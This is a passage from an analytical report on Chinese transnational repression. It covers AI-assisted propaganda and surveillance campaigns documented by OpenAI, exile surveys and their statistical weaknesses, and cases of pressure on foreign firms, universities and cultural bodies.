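The reports mentioned thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and more than 300 foreign platforms. In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. A subordinate trying to impress a superior is unlikely to invent such a low figure, so it deserves more trust than the headcount. OpenAI also found little engagement. The most popular image of Takaichi on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108 views, and no copy of the YouTube video had more than four. The user also admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the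 campaign's accounts within days.

Some tactics do not need a large audience. A fake obituary, for example, can distress a dissident even if only her friends read it. The reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely, and others whose accounts disappeared, but OpenAI could not verify these effects.

### Whether AI has changed scale or only cost

Most of these tactics predate current AI tools. In August 2023 Meta attributed the long-running propaganda network Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and that year American prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents. Jie Lijian's false obituary also dates from the summer of 2023.

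AI seems to have made some of the work cheaper. The user's reports mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling targets, translation, writing posts and internal paperwork, mostly using models run on the teams' own computers. According to one monthly report, the province's teams had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If the reports are right, the operation still employed hundreds of people. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads the investigations at OpenAI, calling these campaigns "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

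Writing posts with less effort did not bring more readers, because reach still depended on an account's followers. In a Russian case from the same OpenAI report, a user connected to the Rybar propaganda network generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, and the least popular, from an account with 827, received 57. Building up followers takes time, and platforms can delete the accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further groups of banned accounts that faced the same constraint. One probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans, complained about the electricity that data centres use, and asked for insults against Li Ying, an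 exile known online as "Teacher Li", which the chatbot refused to write. Most of the posts attracted little or no response.

Hacking attempts may be an exception. Citizen Lab found that GLITTER CARP often confused the names of its invented senders, which suggests automation with little human checking. The alert that Tohti couldn't read may be an example of this. Kuochun Hung, who runs the Taiwanese organisation that GLITTER CARP targeted, noticed that a link from a supposed journalist ended in "source=chatgpt.com", a sign that the impostor had used ChatGPT for research. Such automation could multiply the number of attempts, but nobody has published a count from before and after the new tools appeared.

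Surveillance can also work without an online following. The second group in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked the chatbot to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", a category that also appears in the Tekes slides, and send warnings. The chatbot gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI also reports that Chinese government entities had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of "Uyghur-related" people. These requests show interest in such systems, but we can't tell from them whether anyone built one.

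OpenAI is not a neutral source. It competes with Chinese developers, describes its products as "democratic AI" and has an interest in linking opposition to data centres with Beijing, although it found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. It also sees only what people type into its products. If Chinese teams mostly run models on their own machines, OpenAI will miss most of their work, and the people it catches may be unusually careless.

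### The letters about Carmen Lau

Hong Kong police put a bounty on Carmen Lau, a former district councillor, in December 2024. The following March, five of her neighbours in a town near London received an anonymous letter from Hong Kong that included her photograph and encouraged them to hand her over to the Chinese embassy and collect the bounty. Hong Kong's Security Bureau told ICIJ that the government does not send anonymous letters.

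In November 2025 Lau's local member of parliament told her that Maidenhead residents had received a new set of letters. The letters were written as if from Lau and contained faked pictures of her as a sex worker. They were posted in Macau and went to at least half a dozen of her former neighbours, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. *Hong Kong activist 'terrified' as sexually explicit deepfake images sent to UK* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2025) reports that Lau believes China was behind the letters and that police are investigating. *Hong Kong's feminist backslide* (Loi, 2026) reports that similar images of overseas Hong Kong activists were sent to Australia.

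Headlines described the pictures as AI-generated, but Lau told the BBC, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that they were "AI-generated or photo-shopped". Nobody has established which, and it makes little difference to the harm, since a moderately skilled person could have made such pictures 20 years ago. If the sender did use AI, it saved perhaps an afternoon's work. The more important work was finding out where Lau used to live and who her neighbours were.

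Nobody has publicly identified the sender either. The Macau postmark, the earlier letters and the emails that Citizen Lab traced all make a Chinese state link plausible, but the sender could also have been a patriotic volunteer who had read the police notice. The Hong Kong authorities would still share some responsibility in that case, because the police's public offer of money for a named woman could prompt a volunteer to act without orders.

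### Who is on the target lists

| Source | Exiles, minorities and Taiwanese | Other foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| American charges, 2025 | Dissidents | News organisations, American agencies, universities |
| Citizen Lab, April 2026 | Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists | ICIJ's journalists, a reporter covering the Pentagon |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Li Ying, Hui Bo, Jie Lijian and others | Takaichi, staff of Safeguard Defenders |
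| OpenAI, June 2026 | Li Ying and other Chinese commentators | American readers, OpenAI itself |

Most known targets of the harassment have family or ethnic ties to China, but the sources exaggerate this pattern to an unknown degree. Citizen Lab hears from activists because it works with them. Proofpoint, which looked at other targets, found the same infrastructure in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and more than 100 of the domains had no known connection to attacks on activists. Researchers also attribute attacks to China partly because the victims are people Beijing dislikes, so they are less likely to attribute an attack to China when Beijing has no known quarrel with the victim.

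Like Freedom House, some researchers leave out foreigners with no ties to China by birth or ancestry from the start. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* for the Canadian board that decides refugee claims, so it examines the monitoring of Chinese citizens and people with such ties. They warn that techniques known from other countries may already have reached Canada without anyone documenting them. A foreign passport only partly protects people with ties to China. In 2026 Malaysia detained and deported Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur with American citizenship who had come to launch a book about the repression of Uyghurs. He told ICIJ that Beijing had pressed the Malaysian government to act, and a contact of his in Malaysia confirmed this.

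Foreigners without such ties were targeted for different reasons. Government agencies and chip companies are normal targets of espionage. The American public and OpenAI were targets of propaganda, not threats. Alecci and the staff of Safeguard Defenders, whose founder Peter Dahlin is Swedish, had exposed how Beijing treats its critics, so the attacks on them are evidence of an attempt to control what foreigners say about China (level 2). The account that abused Safeguard Defenders online also posted against Takaichi, so the same operators seem to target both exiles and foreigners.

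The Takaichi campaign comes closest to interference in how another country is governed (level 4), because Chinese police apparently tried to turn Japanese voters against a national politician over immigration and prices. But it was prompted by her remarks about China, and the plan contained no demand about how Japan should govern itself. Rybar's user drew up plans for covert campaigns in African countries, including what looked like an election interference team, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that Rybar had carried out the plans, but they would have involved more interference in other countries' internal politics than anything in the Chinese user's reports.

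## Surveys and interviews of Uyghurs, Hong Kongers and other exiles

Since 2021, researchers and campaign groups have asked Uyghurs, Hong Kongers and Chinese students abroad what pressure they have faced and what they have given up because of it. Police files describe what officers wanted exiles to do, but only the exiles know whether they did it. Their answers are harder to verify than messages on a seized phone.

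### Who answered

The most detailed work on Uyghurs is Tobin and Elimä's *We know you better than you know yourself* (2023), from the University of Sheffield. Tobin and Elimä sent an anonymous survey to Uyghurs in Turkey and Britain through people they knew, who passed it on. More than 120 people answered in Turkey and 30 in Britain. The survey failed in Thailand because most Uyghurs there are in immigration detention. They also held 58 interviews (28 in Turkey, 18 in Britain and 12 in Thailand).

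In Turkey, about 80% of respondents said Chinese police or officials had threatened them or their families, compared with about two-thirds in Britain. The survey also asked whether officials had offered contact with relatives in exchange for silence or information. Two-thirds of respondents in Britain had received such an offer. For Turkey, the share is nearly 60% in the survey's text but more than a third in a chart, perhaps because the text also counts offers of a safe return home.

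*Your Family Will Suffer* (Hall and Jardine, 2021) surveyed 72 Uyghurs in North America, Australia, Europe and Japan for the Uyghur Human Rights Project and the Oxus Society. The North American communities received an English questionnaire, and the others later received one in Uyghur so that only Uyghurs could answer it. Of the respondents, 95.8% thought they faced particular digital threats and 73.5% said they had experienced such threats. The questions were about online security, so people whose phones had been hacked had more reason to reply.

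Amnesty International interviewed 32 students between June 2023 and April 2024 for *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024). Twelve came from Hong Kong and the rest from mainland China. They had studied in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain or the United States. Ten said Chinese officials had approached their families to stop the students criticising the government.

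The largest survey covers Hong Kongers in Britain. The campaign group Hong Kong Watch ran it in March 2026 and received more than 1,000 responses. *Transnational Repression of Hong Kongers in the UK Is Disturbingly Common* (Benson, 2026) reports that 66% of respondents felt at risk of transnational repression and 32% said they had experienced it in the past year.

Britain has no official figure comparable to these. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence from activists such as Carmen Lau and Chloe Cheung for its inquiry into transnational repression. According to Amnesty International UK, the committee found that Britain had no clear legal definition of the practice, collected too little data on it and gave victims no dedicated place to report it.

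### One man, his mother and a dinner invitation

The case of a 40-year-old Uyghur man who reached Britain in 2022 and applied for asylum illustrates coercion by proxy. He had been unable to contact his family directly since 2017 and could speak to his 80-year-old mother only when the Xinjiang police arranged it. He gave Tobin and Elimä recordings of several calls from those police.

The police named four prominent Uyghur activists, two of them British citizens, and told him to win their trust. When Dolkun Isa, president of the World Uyghur Congress, was due in Britain, an officer told him to take Isa to dinner. The man said he couldn't afford it, so the officer told him to borrow from a particular Uyghur restaurant until money arrived. If the owner refused, the officer said, the police would contact the owner's relatives in Xinjiang. The police also coached him to ask activists for advice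 about starting a small business, and to talk about his troubles as a refugee so that people would pity him. They allowed him to shout at protests but told him never to speak to a journalist.

One Uyghur interviewee tried making excuses to the police. When they wanted him to monitor BBC reports about Uyghurs, he said his internet connection was slow, and they told him to find a faster one. When he asked to see his mother, the officer said, "Don't worry, we'll arrange it." He told the researchers that he struggled with suicidal thoughts and had cut himself off from other Uyghurs, because anyone who could threaten him could threaten them too.

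The police needed only a telephone to do this. They could pressure the son through his mother, and a restaurant owner through the son. They could also reach the restaurant owner's own relatives.

Erbaqyt Otarbay, an ethnic Kazakh from Xinjiang, moved to Kazakhstan after his release from an internment camp in 2019 and spoke to journalists. Police from his home district in China called him, asked him to return and reminded him that his family was still in Xinjiang. Kazakh police repeated the warning in person, citing their country's good relations with China. In 2021 he flew to London anyway to testify at the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel. The calls from Kazakhstan, which had included a job offer, stopped once he had testified. But his relatives deleted him from the messaging app WeChat after Chinese police threatened them, and his wife had already divorced him in the hope of protecting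 their children.

### The journey home

Students face a different risk, since most expect to return to China. Zhang Yadi, a 22-year-old Chinese student, campaigned for the Tibetan community while in France. When she visited her family in China in the summer of 2025, the authorities detained her for "inciting separatism", according to Belltower.News, a German news site. The site reported in 2026 that the authorities had held her without outside contact ever since.

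France could have refused to extradite Zhang, but it could not protect her once she had flown home. Chinese officials can also force returning travellers to inform on others. Belltower.News reports that officials questioned a Tibetan at the airport on his way into China and made him identify in a photograph Tenzyn Zöchbauer, who runs a Tibet support group in Germany.

Nobody has published the share of student critics detained on return. With an estimated 900,000 Chinese students abroad, the average risk is probably tiny, but one well-known detention can frighten thousands of people who cannot estimate their own risk. Nearly half of the students who spoke to Amnesty International were afraid to go home, and six saw no option but to seek asylum.

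### What people gave up

| Reported effect | Who reported it | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor themselves to some degree | Chinese and Hong Kong students | Virtually all of 32 | Amnesty International |
| Changed the focus of their studies | The same students | A third | Amnesty International |
| Fear that fellow students will report them | The same students | Nearly half | Amnesty International |
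| Avoid public events | Hong Kongers in Britain | 42% | Benson |
| Separated from family, usually by lost contact | Uyghurs in Britain | About 87% | Tobin and Elimä |
| Do not feel safe from the Chinese state | Uyghurs in Britain | About half | Tobin and Elimä |

Some people cut off contact with their relatives, hoping to protect them. One Uyghur businessman in Turkey avoids trouble by never socialising with other Uyghurs. Zöchbauer told Belltower.News that her group doesn't know the real names of some Tibetans it works with.

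The distrust has a basis in fact. Uyghurs in Istanbul caught a man who had photographed 45 people, and messages on his phone showed that Chinese police had promised him 500 Turkish lira, then about 178 yuan, per picture. But suspicion can fall on innocent people. Several interviewees in Turkey were wary of new arrivals mainly because the newcomers had no obvious job and spent their time in popular restaurants.

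Pressure can also backfire. Hall and Jardine found that some previously apolitical Uyghurs became activists after Chinese authorities targeted them. Benson thinks the rewards for Lau and Cheung worked against the Hong Kong authorities, because they brought both women far more attention from journalists and politicians. Hong Kongers who avoid public events still often sign petitions and write letters.

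Tobin and Elimä also found that Chinese police often stopped calling people who firmly refused to cooperate. A woman in Turkey who said she would report only on herself heard nothing more after 2019. The researchers think the police have sorted people into those who will work for them and those who won't. The police may also have run out of threats, since some who refused already had relatives in detention.

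More recent interviews suggest that Beijing is replacing threats with offers. Adrian Zenz, who supplied the police records for China Targets, and Muetter Tohti interviewed 11 Uyghur researchers and activists for a journal article published in July 2026. According to Introvigne's summary, they found that Beijing increasingly lets people visit relatives in Xinjiang, and that those who hope to visit become reluctant to speak out. A survey limited to threats would show this as an improvement.

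### Why the percentages are uncertain

The findings probably overstate the problem because of how researchers found respondents. Tobin and Elimä used snowball sampling, in which contacts lead to more contacts, and this can miss people outside activist circles. Before publishing its results, Hong Kong Watch had described what seems to be the same questionnaire as a "survey on UK-China policy", a subject likely to attract the politically engaged. It published the results alongside a call for tougher British measures against China.

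Fear distorts the results in the other direction, and nobody knows which distortion is larger. People under pressure from the police may not dare to answer. Several Uyghurs in Britain refused to take part, some because they thought the government would do nothing.

The samples are also small. If the 30 Uyghurs in Britain had been a random sample, the margin of error on the two-thirds who reported threats would be about 17 percentage points. For the 80% in Turkey it would be about seven. The two ranges overlap, so the survey cannot show that threats are more common in Turkey. Transnational repression of Uyghurs is "universal", as Tobin and Elimä call it, only under their broad definition, which includes separation from family. One student told them that nobody from China had contacted him in Britain.

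Self-report is more reliable for some claims than for others. One student in the Amnesty study said that Chinese officials had telephoned their father within hours of a vigil to complain about it, and in a case like that there is little doubt who is responsible. "Infiltration" is much harder to judge, because a respondent has to decide whether a stranger at a meeting was an agent. Benson says one-fifth of respondents had experienced it in the past year, and estimates from this that roughly 40,000 Hong Kongers in Britain had. Hong Kong Watch's own press release gives 16.8%, which would be about 34,000 of the 200,000 people in Benson's estimate. Both totals assume that the respondents were typical, and without that assumption we know only that about 170 people reported infiltration.

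The survey began weeks after a Hong Kong court convicted Anna Kwok's father. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls this the first time Hong Kong has convicted a relative of an overseas activist over the activist's peaceful advocacy. The news probably raised the share of respondents (86%) who said that attending public events in Britain put their relatives at risk. The Migration Observatory's *Hong Kong BNOs living in the UK* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 160,000 people who arrived on the Hong Kong visa from 2021 to 2025 came because they did not feel safe at home, so some of the fear that the survey measured may predate their move.

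None of these studies has a comparison group. Many migrants never attend a protest, so some of the 42% might have stayed at home anyway. Nobody asked Iranian or Russian exiles the same questions, so these percentages can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio. Dirks and colleagues describe threats to relatives as a specific feature of China's monitoring abroad, but this is a judgement from case research, not a measured difference.

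### What a better study would need

The Home Office knows who holds the Hong Kong visas, so it could post invitations to a random sample of holders on behalf of a university, without learning who replied. Britain has only 500 to 600 Uyghurs, so researchers could try to invite all of them.

Researchers should first ask people how many public events they have attended, without mentioning China, and only then ask why they stayed away from others. They could also compare Hong Kongers who have close relatives in the city with those who have none. If fear for relatives keeps people at home, the second group should attend more often. Running the survey before and after a new round of police rewards would show whether the rewards change behaviour. Including exiles from other authoritarian states would provide a base rate.

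A list experiment could reduce respondents' fear of answering. Researchers show a randomly chosen half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have avoided a protest because of relatives in China". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of respondents have avoided a protest for this reason, although nobody has had to admit it.

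### Silence without force abroad

Even heavily discounted for these weaknesses, the evidence that Beijing silences some people in countries it does not control is hard to dismiss. Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and mainland students give similar accounts, some of which include recordings. Beijing rarely needs force in the host state, but it relies on force in China, where police can detain a relative or confiscate a passport.

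That dependence also limits whom this repression can reach. A Canadian professor with no family in China and no plans to go there has little to fear from pressure on relatives, so the surveys support a forecast about level 1 and only a small part of level 2.

The host state's independence from China also matters. Uyghurs in Britain told Tobin and Elimä that they feared for their relatives but not that Britain would deport them. In Turkey, people who had spoken to journalists said they were refused visas and citizenship without explanation, and some faced deportation. Otarbay heard the same warning from police in two countries. If China dominated AI, it could expect more governments to behave as Kazakhstan did, and it could have the capacity to keep calling people its officers now leave alone.

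## Pressure on foreign firms, universities and cultural bodies over speech

Beijing can put pressure on people who have no relatives in China through the organisations that employ or publish them. A Canadian professor may work for a university that recruits Chinese students, and an American basketball manager may work for a league that sells its games to Chinese television. These cases are therefore better evidence of control over what anyone says about China (level 2) than pressure on exiles through their families is.

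### How the pressure works

Chinese officials decide how easily each foreign company can sell in China. Adachi, Brown and Zenglein (2022), in *Fasten Your Seatbelts*, a study for the German research institute MERICS, describe how officials use this power. Regulators can hold up a company's goods at customs, shut it out of public contracts or fine it under labour or safety rules, and the company often cannot prove that politics was the reason. State media or a Party body can also criticise a brand, after which social media users call for a boycott and online shops may remove the brand's products. Bohman and Pårup (2025), in *Sveriges sårbarhet för Kinas ekonomiska sanktioner*, find that Beijing historically relied mainly on informal measures like these, but has also used formal sanctions and export controls since 2018.

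Informal measures let officials attribute the result to the anger of ordinary customers, some of which is real. Adachi and colleagues consider any successful boycott at least indirectly the government's work, because the authorities monitor Chinese social media closely. This slightly overstates the government's role, since it can tolerate a campaign without starting it.

Pressure can also work without an official demand. Once a few well-known companies have suffered, others avoid the subject. *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020), a study by PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, quotes a scholar who calls film companies "increasingly savvy and increasingly paranoid".

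### Marriott, the airlines and the NBA

In January 2018 the American hotel company Marriott sent customers a questionnaire that listed Tibet and Taiwan as separate countries. According to the Lowy Institute's *Balancing act*, the Chinese authorities investigated it for a possible breach of the cyber-security law. Marriott had to close its Chinese website and app for a week, and it apologised. Chinese pressure also contributed to Marriott's dismissal of an American employee in Omaha, Nebraska, who had used a company account to "like" a Tibetan group's post praising the questionnaire.

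That April, China's civil aviation regulator told 36 foreign airlines to stop describing Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau as if they were countries. The White House called the demand "Orwellian nonsense". By the July deadline, American, Delta and United had nevertheless removed "Taiwan" from their booking pages and listed only the city of Taipei. Changing a website cost them almost nothing, while refusing might have lost them routes to the mainland. Travellers in the United States now saw wording that American companies had changed to satisfy a Chinese regulator. Beijing probably succeeded because the matter was too small for Washington to do more than protest.

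In October 2019 Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets, an American team in the National Basketball Association (NBA), posted a picture with the words "Fight for freedom, stand with Hong Kong". Quartz's *Can a foreign brand recover from a Chinese consumer boycott* notes that he soon deleted it. China's state broadcaster stopped showing NBA games anyway, and Chinese sponsors suspended their deals. Adam Silver, the NBA commissioner, said the Chinese government had asked him to dismiss Morey, but China's foreign ministry denied this.

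The NBA first called the post regrettable. Silver then defended Morey's right to make it, and Morey kept his job. Silver later estimated the league's losses at several hundred million dollars. Chinese state television did not resume regular broadcasts of NBA games until 2022, and the league played exhibition games in Macau in October 2025. The NBA could afford to stand by Morey, but a smaller organisation might not have been able to.

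### H&M and Zoom

In March 2021 the Communist Youth League, the Party's youth organisation, accused the Swedish clothing company H&M on social media of spreading lies. H&M had expressed concern about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang's cotton industry. China Observers' *Chinese Consumer Boycotts May Have Abated* notes that the post came two days after the European Union, the United States and others imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang. The timing suggests that Beijing was punishing a company in response to the sanctions.

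H&M did not apologise. China's biggest online marketplaces removed its products, but not those of any other company in the dispute. China had been H&M's fourth-largest market, and six months later it was no longer in the top ten. The company closed about 140 shops there, though pandemic restrictions make it hard to tell how many of these the boycott caused. Its online shop returned to Tmall, a leading Chinese marketplace, in August 2022.

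Nike had been about as outspoken as H&M but suffered less. Hillevi Pårup suggests in the China Observers article that H&M was an easier target, since Nike had spent 40 years building its brand in China while H&M was struggling to please customers and had many substitutes. Inditex, which owns Zara, withdrew its statement on forced labour when the boycotts began, although no state-affiliated body had complained about it directly.

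The Zoom case contains the most detailed allegations of orders from Chinese officials. In May and June 2020, people in the United States used Zoom, an American video-calling service, to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* alleges that Xinjiang Jin, the company's main contact with Chinese police and intelligence, helped end at least four such meetings. Prosecutors called his employer "Company-1", but Zoom confirmed that it was the company, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020).

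Prosecutors say Jin's associates opened accounts in the names of dissidents and fabricated evidence that the participants supported terrorism or distributed child pornography. Jin then used the resulting complaints to persuade American colleagues to shut down the meetings and the hosts' accounts. Chinese authorities briefly detained one planned speaker, and told another participant's relatives to make that person stop criticising the government.

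A later version of the charges named six officers of the Ministry of Public Security and two officials of China's internet regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee* alleges that they had been working with Jin against dissidents in the United States since 2018. Jin once moved a New York dissident's meetings to a slow server. All ten defendants are believed to be in China, so no court has tested these allegations. Zoom restored the accounts and promised in June 2020 that Beijing's requests would no longer affect anyone outside mainland China.

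If the charges are accurate, Zoom's American managers thought they were enforcing rules against terrorism and child abuse. The police needed only one employee within their reach and did not have to threaten the company's revenue. A firm can therefore end up enforcing Chinese censorship without its leaders deciding to comply.

### What the boycott counts add

These cases are famous and may not be typical. The Swedish National China Centre, a research body funded largely by the Swedish government, tried to count boycotts systematically. The Business of Fashion reports that the centre found at least 78 boycotts of foreign companies from 2016 to 2021, more than six times as many as in the preceding eight years. Chinascope's *Chinese Government Organized Boycotts against Western Companies* gives the total since 2008 as 90. That leaves 12 for the earlier period, so the yearly rate rose from about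 1.5 to 13.

Companies' responses varied greatly with the subject of the dispute. More than 80% apologised when the issue was China's territorial claims, such as Taiwan, Tibet or the Hong Kong protests, but only about a quarter did when it was their refusal to buy from Xinjiang. Walmart apologised in 2018 for a shop sign that listed Taiwan as a product's place of origin, but not in 2021, when users accused it of removing Xinjiang products. The researchers suggest that firms can tolerate criticism at home over Taiwan, but not accusations of complicity in what some Western parliaments have called genocide. Western opinion and law evidently limit what Beijing can get from a company.

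Apologising did not reliably help. Hugo Boss apologised over Xinjiang and Burberry declined to comment, and neither firm's sales fell significantly. Some users attacked Hugo Boss as two-faced. Pårup, who worked on the study, concluded that the best option may be "to try to avoid the public eye altogether", which amounts to advising firms to censor themselves.

The Swedish researchers found evidence of state support in nearly a third of the boycotts, and Pårup thinks the true share is higher. Chinascope's claim that the Party is behind the boycotts in general goes beyond this evidence, because people who are angry about a map of China can join a boycott without official instructions.

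Adachi and colleagues compiled a broader list of 123 cases of economic coercion between February 2010 and March 2022, including pressure on governments. Traditional disputes over sovereignty, security and territory triggered 75% of them. When a company had caused the offense, the response was a boycott in 56% of cases. About a fifth of all the cases were threats that Beijing never clearly carried out.

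Both lists include only public cases, and the missing ones could distort the apology rate in either direction. A company that apologises within an hour may stop a boycott before researchers notice it, which would make the recorded rate too low. Another may ignore a few hundred angry posts until users lose interest, and leaving it out would make companies look more compliant than they are. Adachi and colleagues believe most coercion stays hidden because companies fear retaliation if they complain. They add that European firms may quietly try to soften their own governments' positions on China, which a list of boycotts would not capture.

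Fewer boycotts would not necessarily be good news either. Pårup observed in 2022 that few had emerged since the one against H&M. She thought the authorities might have silenced loud nationalists before that year's Party congress, or companies might have become more hesitant to touch sensitive subjects. In the second case, the decline would mean that the pressure had worked.

*International norms clash with China's consumer nationalism*, a peer-reviewed study of four boycotts between 2016 and 2021, found that the cosmetics brand Lancôme and the airline Cathay Pacific reversed their positions, while H&M and the NBA did not. Cathay Pacific is based in Hong Kong and depends on mainland airspace, so it had little freedom to refuse. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that organisations can refuse more easily when most of their business is outside mainland China.

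### Films that nobody made

Researchers have studied self-censorship more in film than in any other industry. China admits only 34 foreign films a year on terms that give the studio a share of ticket sales, and censors must approve each one. PEN America found that studios cut scenes for the Chinese version, sometimes change the version shown everywhere else, and try to guess before filming what the censors will dislike.

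In 1997 Hollywood released three films that angered Beijing: *Kundun* and *Seven Years in Tibet*, both about Tibet, and *Red Corner*, about the Chinese justice system. China barred the companies behind them from doing business there for five years. A Disney subsidiary had produced *Kundun*, and in 1998 Disney's head, Michael Eisner, apologised to China's premier and promised to prevent such films in future. The Chinese box office was then about the size of Peru's. By 2020 it rivalled that of the United States, and studio professionals told PEN America that no major studio could make such a film.

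PEN America acknowledges that its evidence is limited. The five biggest studios declined to comment or did not reply, and most interviewees insisted on anonymity and spoke in generalities. PEN America could not count the films that studios abandoned. Studios also had an ordinary commercial reason not to repeat *Kundun*, since Eisner told the premier that nobody had watched it.

A working paper by the economists Konrad Adler and Simon Fuchs uses data on American films released internationally from 2004 to 2019. A 2012 trade agreement gave Hollywood better access to Chinese cinemas. The Atlanta Fed's *Hollywood Targets China Market with Sequels, Remakes, Spinoffs* (2022) reports that studios then made more sequels, remakes and science fiction, and invested less in comedies and films with an adult rating. The change was stronger for kinds of film that Chinese censors were likely to approve.

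Adler and Fuchs expected Chinese audiences' tastes to matter as well as censorship, and the two effects are hard to separate. Jokes translate badly, so a studio would make fewer comedies for any large foreign audience. The data also sort films by type, not by political content, and would not include a drama about a Uyghur family that a producer dropped after one conversation. The paper is therefore good evidence that China's market changed what Americans could watch, but weaker evidence that Beijing's politics did.

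### A university, a gallery and a protest song

Universities also depend on access to China for students and research. Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University in England, led research on Uyghur forced labour in the supply chains of industries such as solar panels and clothing. Human Rights Watch's *Chinese Government Threatens Academic Freedom in the UK* (2025) reports that state security officers interrogated one of the university's staff in Beijing, and that a Chinese company named in one of the studies sued for defamation in Britain. In late 2024 the university decided not to publish Murphy's final study, and in February 2025 it removed earlier ones from its website.

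Murphy hired human rights lawyers and, according to *UK university caved to China pressure over forced labour research*, forced the university to reverse its decision. Times Higher Education's *Sheffield Hallam apologises to China scholar over publication ban* (2025) reports that the university also apologised to her. A BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Professor Laura Murphy says her academic freedom was traded for access* says that David Lammy, then foreign secretary, warned his Chinese counterpart that Britain would not tolerate attempts to suppress academic freedom.

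The university's motive is disputed. BUILA's *UK uni maintains China research pause not tied to “commercial interests”* reports that the university denied acting for commercial reasons and said that China was not a large market for it. Domino Theory's *British University Shut Down Xinjiang Research After Pressure From China*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the university's Chinese student numbers had fallen from 785 to 170. That supports its claim about the size of the market, but is equally consistent with the university having already lost students over the research. The interrogation and the lawsuit would have worried the university even if it had no Chinese students.

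Cases like Murphy's rarely become public, because few academics hire lawyers against their employers. Surveys can reach some of those who don't. The Swedish National China Centre's *Swedish research collaborations with China still increasing but politically more difficult* (2025) found that 39% of the scholars who answered thought expressing political views might harm cooperation with their Chinese partners. The figure measures what they expect, and some of them may never have wanted to say anything political. Journalists also need access to China, so the centre's *Chinese government efforts to influence Swedish media* (2026) advises news organisations to develop ways of reporting on the country from outside, such as working with the diaspora.

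China put pressure on an art gallery in Thailand through the Thai government. In July 2025 the Bangkok Art and Culture Centre opened an exhibition about cooperation between authoritarian states. Within days, Chinese embassy staff and city officials visited the gallery, which removed some works and blacked out the names of Hong Kong, Uyghur and Tibetan artists. In an email that became public, the gallery blamed pressure from the Chinese embassy, passed on by Thailand's foreign ministry and the city authority that supports the gallery. The exhibition's curator, an artist from Myanmar, left for Britain because he feared arrest. As with the deportation of the Uyghur men earlier that year, Beijing relied on Thai officials to act where it had no authority.

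The Hong Kong government went to court to ban "Glory to Hong Kong", the unofficial anthem of the 2019 protests, which organisers of sports events abroad had sometimes played by mistake instead of China's anthem. In 2023 a judge refused the request, partly because of the effect on free speech, but in May 2024 the Court of Appeal prohibited people from distributing the song with seditious or secessionist intent. YouTube blocked the 32 videos named in the order, but only for viewers in Hong Kong. EmuBands, a British company that distributed recordings of the song to streaming services, withdrew them worldwide.

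YouTube treated the Hong Kong court's order as a local law with local effect, as it might treat a German ban on Nazi symbols. EmuBands' response extended the order's effect much further. Small intermediaries have little money for lawyers and little to gain from defending one song, so pressuring them may be the easiest way to censor speech abroad.

### What Beijing asked for

| Case | Subject of the dispute | Effect outside mainland China |
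|---|---|---|
| Marriott, 2018 | Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau | An employee in Nebraska lost his job |
| Airlines, 2018 | Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau | Websites changed for customers everywhere |
| NBA, 2019 | Hong Kong protests | Morey deleted his post but kept his job |
| Zoom, 2020 | Tiananmen massacre | Zoom closed meetings hosted in the United States |
| H&M, 2021 | Xinjiang | No apology, but Inditex withdrew its statement |
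| Protest song, 2024 | Hong Kong | A distributor withdrew the song worldwide |
| Sheffield Hallam, 2024–25 | Xinjiang | The university halted research, then reversed its decision |
| Bangkok gallery, 2025 | Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong | The gallery removed works and artists' names |

All eight disputes concern Beijing's core interests or the Party's history, and the targets include people with no ties to China. No one pressed Marriott about its views on American elections, or Sheffield Hallam about how it governs itself beyond its treatment of research on Xinjiang. The alleged demand to dismiss Morey interfered with an American employer's decisions, but it was about Hong Kong.

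The list of sensitive subjects has grown, however. A quarter of the cases that Adachi and colleagues collected involved newer subjects, such as inquiries into the origin of Covid-19 and restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The researchers link the wider range of subjects to China's growing economic strength, so it is reasonable to expect a stronger China to take offence at more things. The newer subjects all still concern how foreigners treat or describe China, but a government with interests everywhere could apply that description to a great deal.

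Pressure over party donations comes closest to interference in another society's internal politics. In November 2021 Chinese authorities fined the mainland businesses of Far Eastern Group, a Taiwanese conglomerate that had donated to politicians in Taiwan's governing party. Beijing warned that companies could not support Taiwan's independence and also make money on the mainland. The group's chairman then wrote in a newspaper that he opposed independence. If Beijing made a German carmaker stop funding a German party, that would be good evidence of Beijing's interest in how other countries are governed (level 4). The Taiwan case is weaker evidence, for the same reason as Hong Kong.

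### Who can afford to refuse

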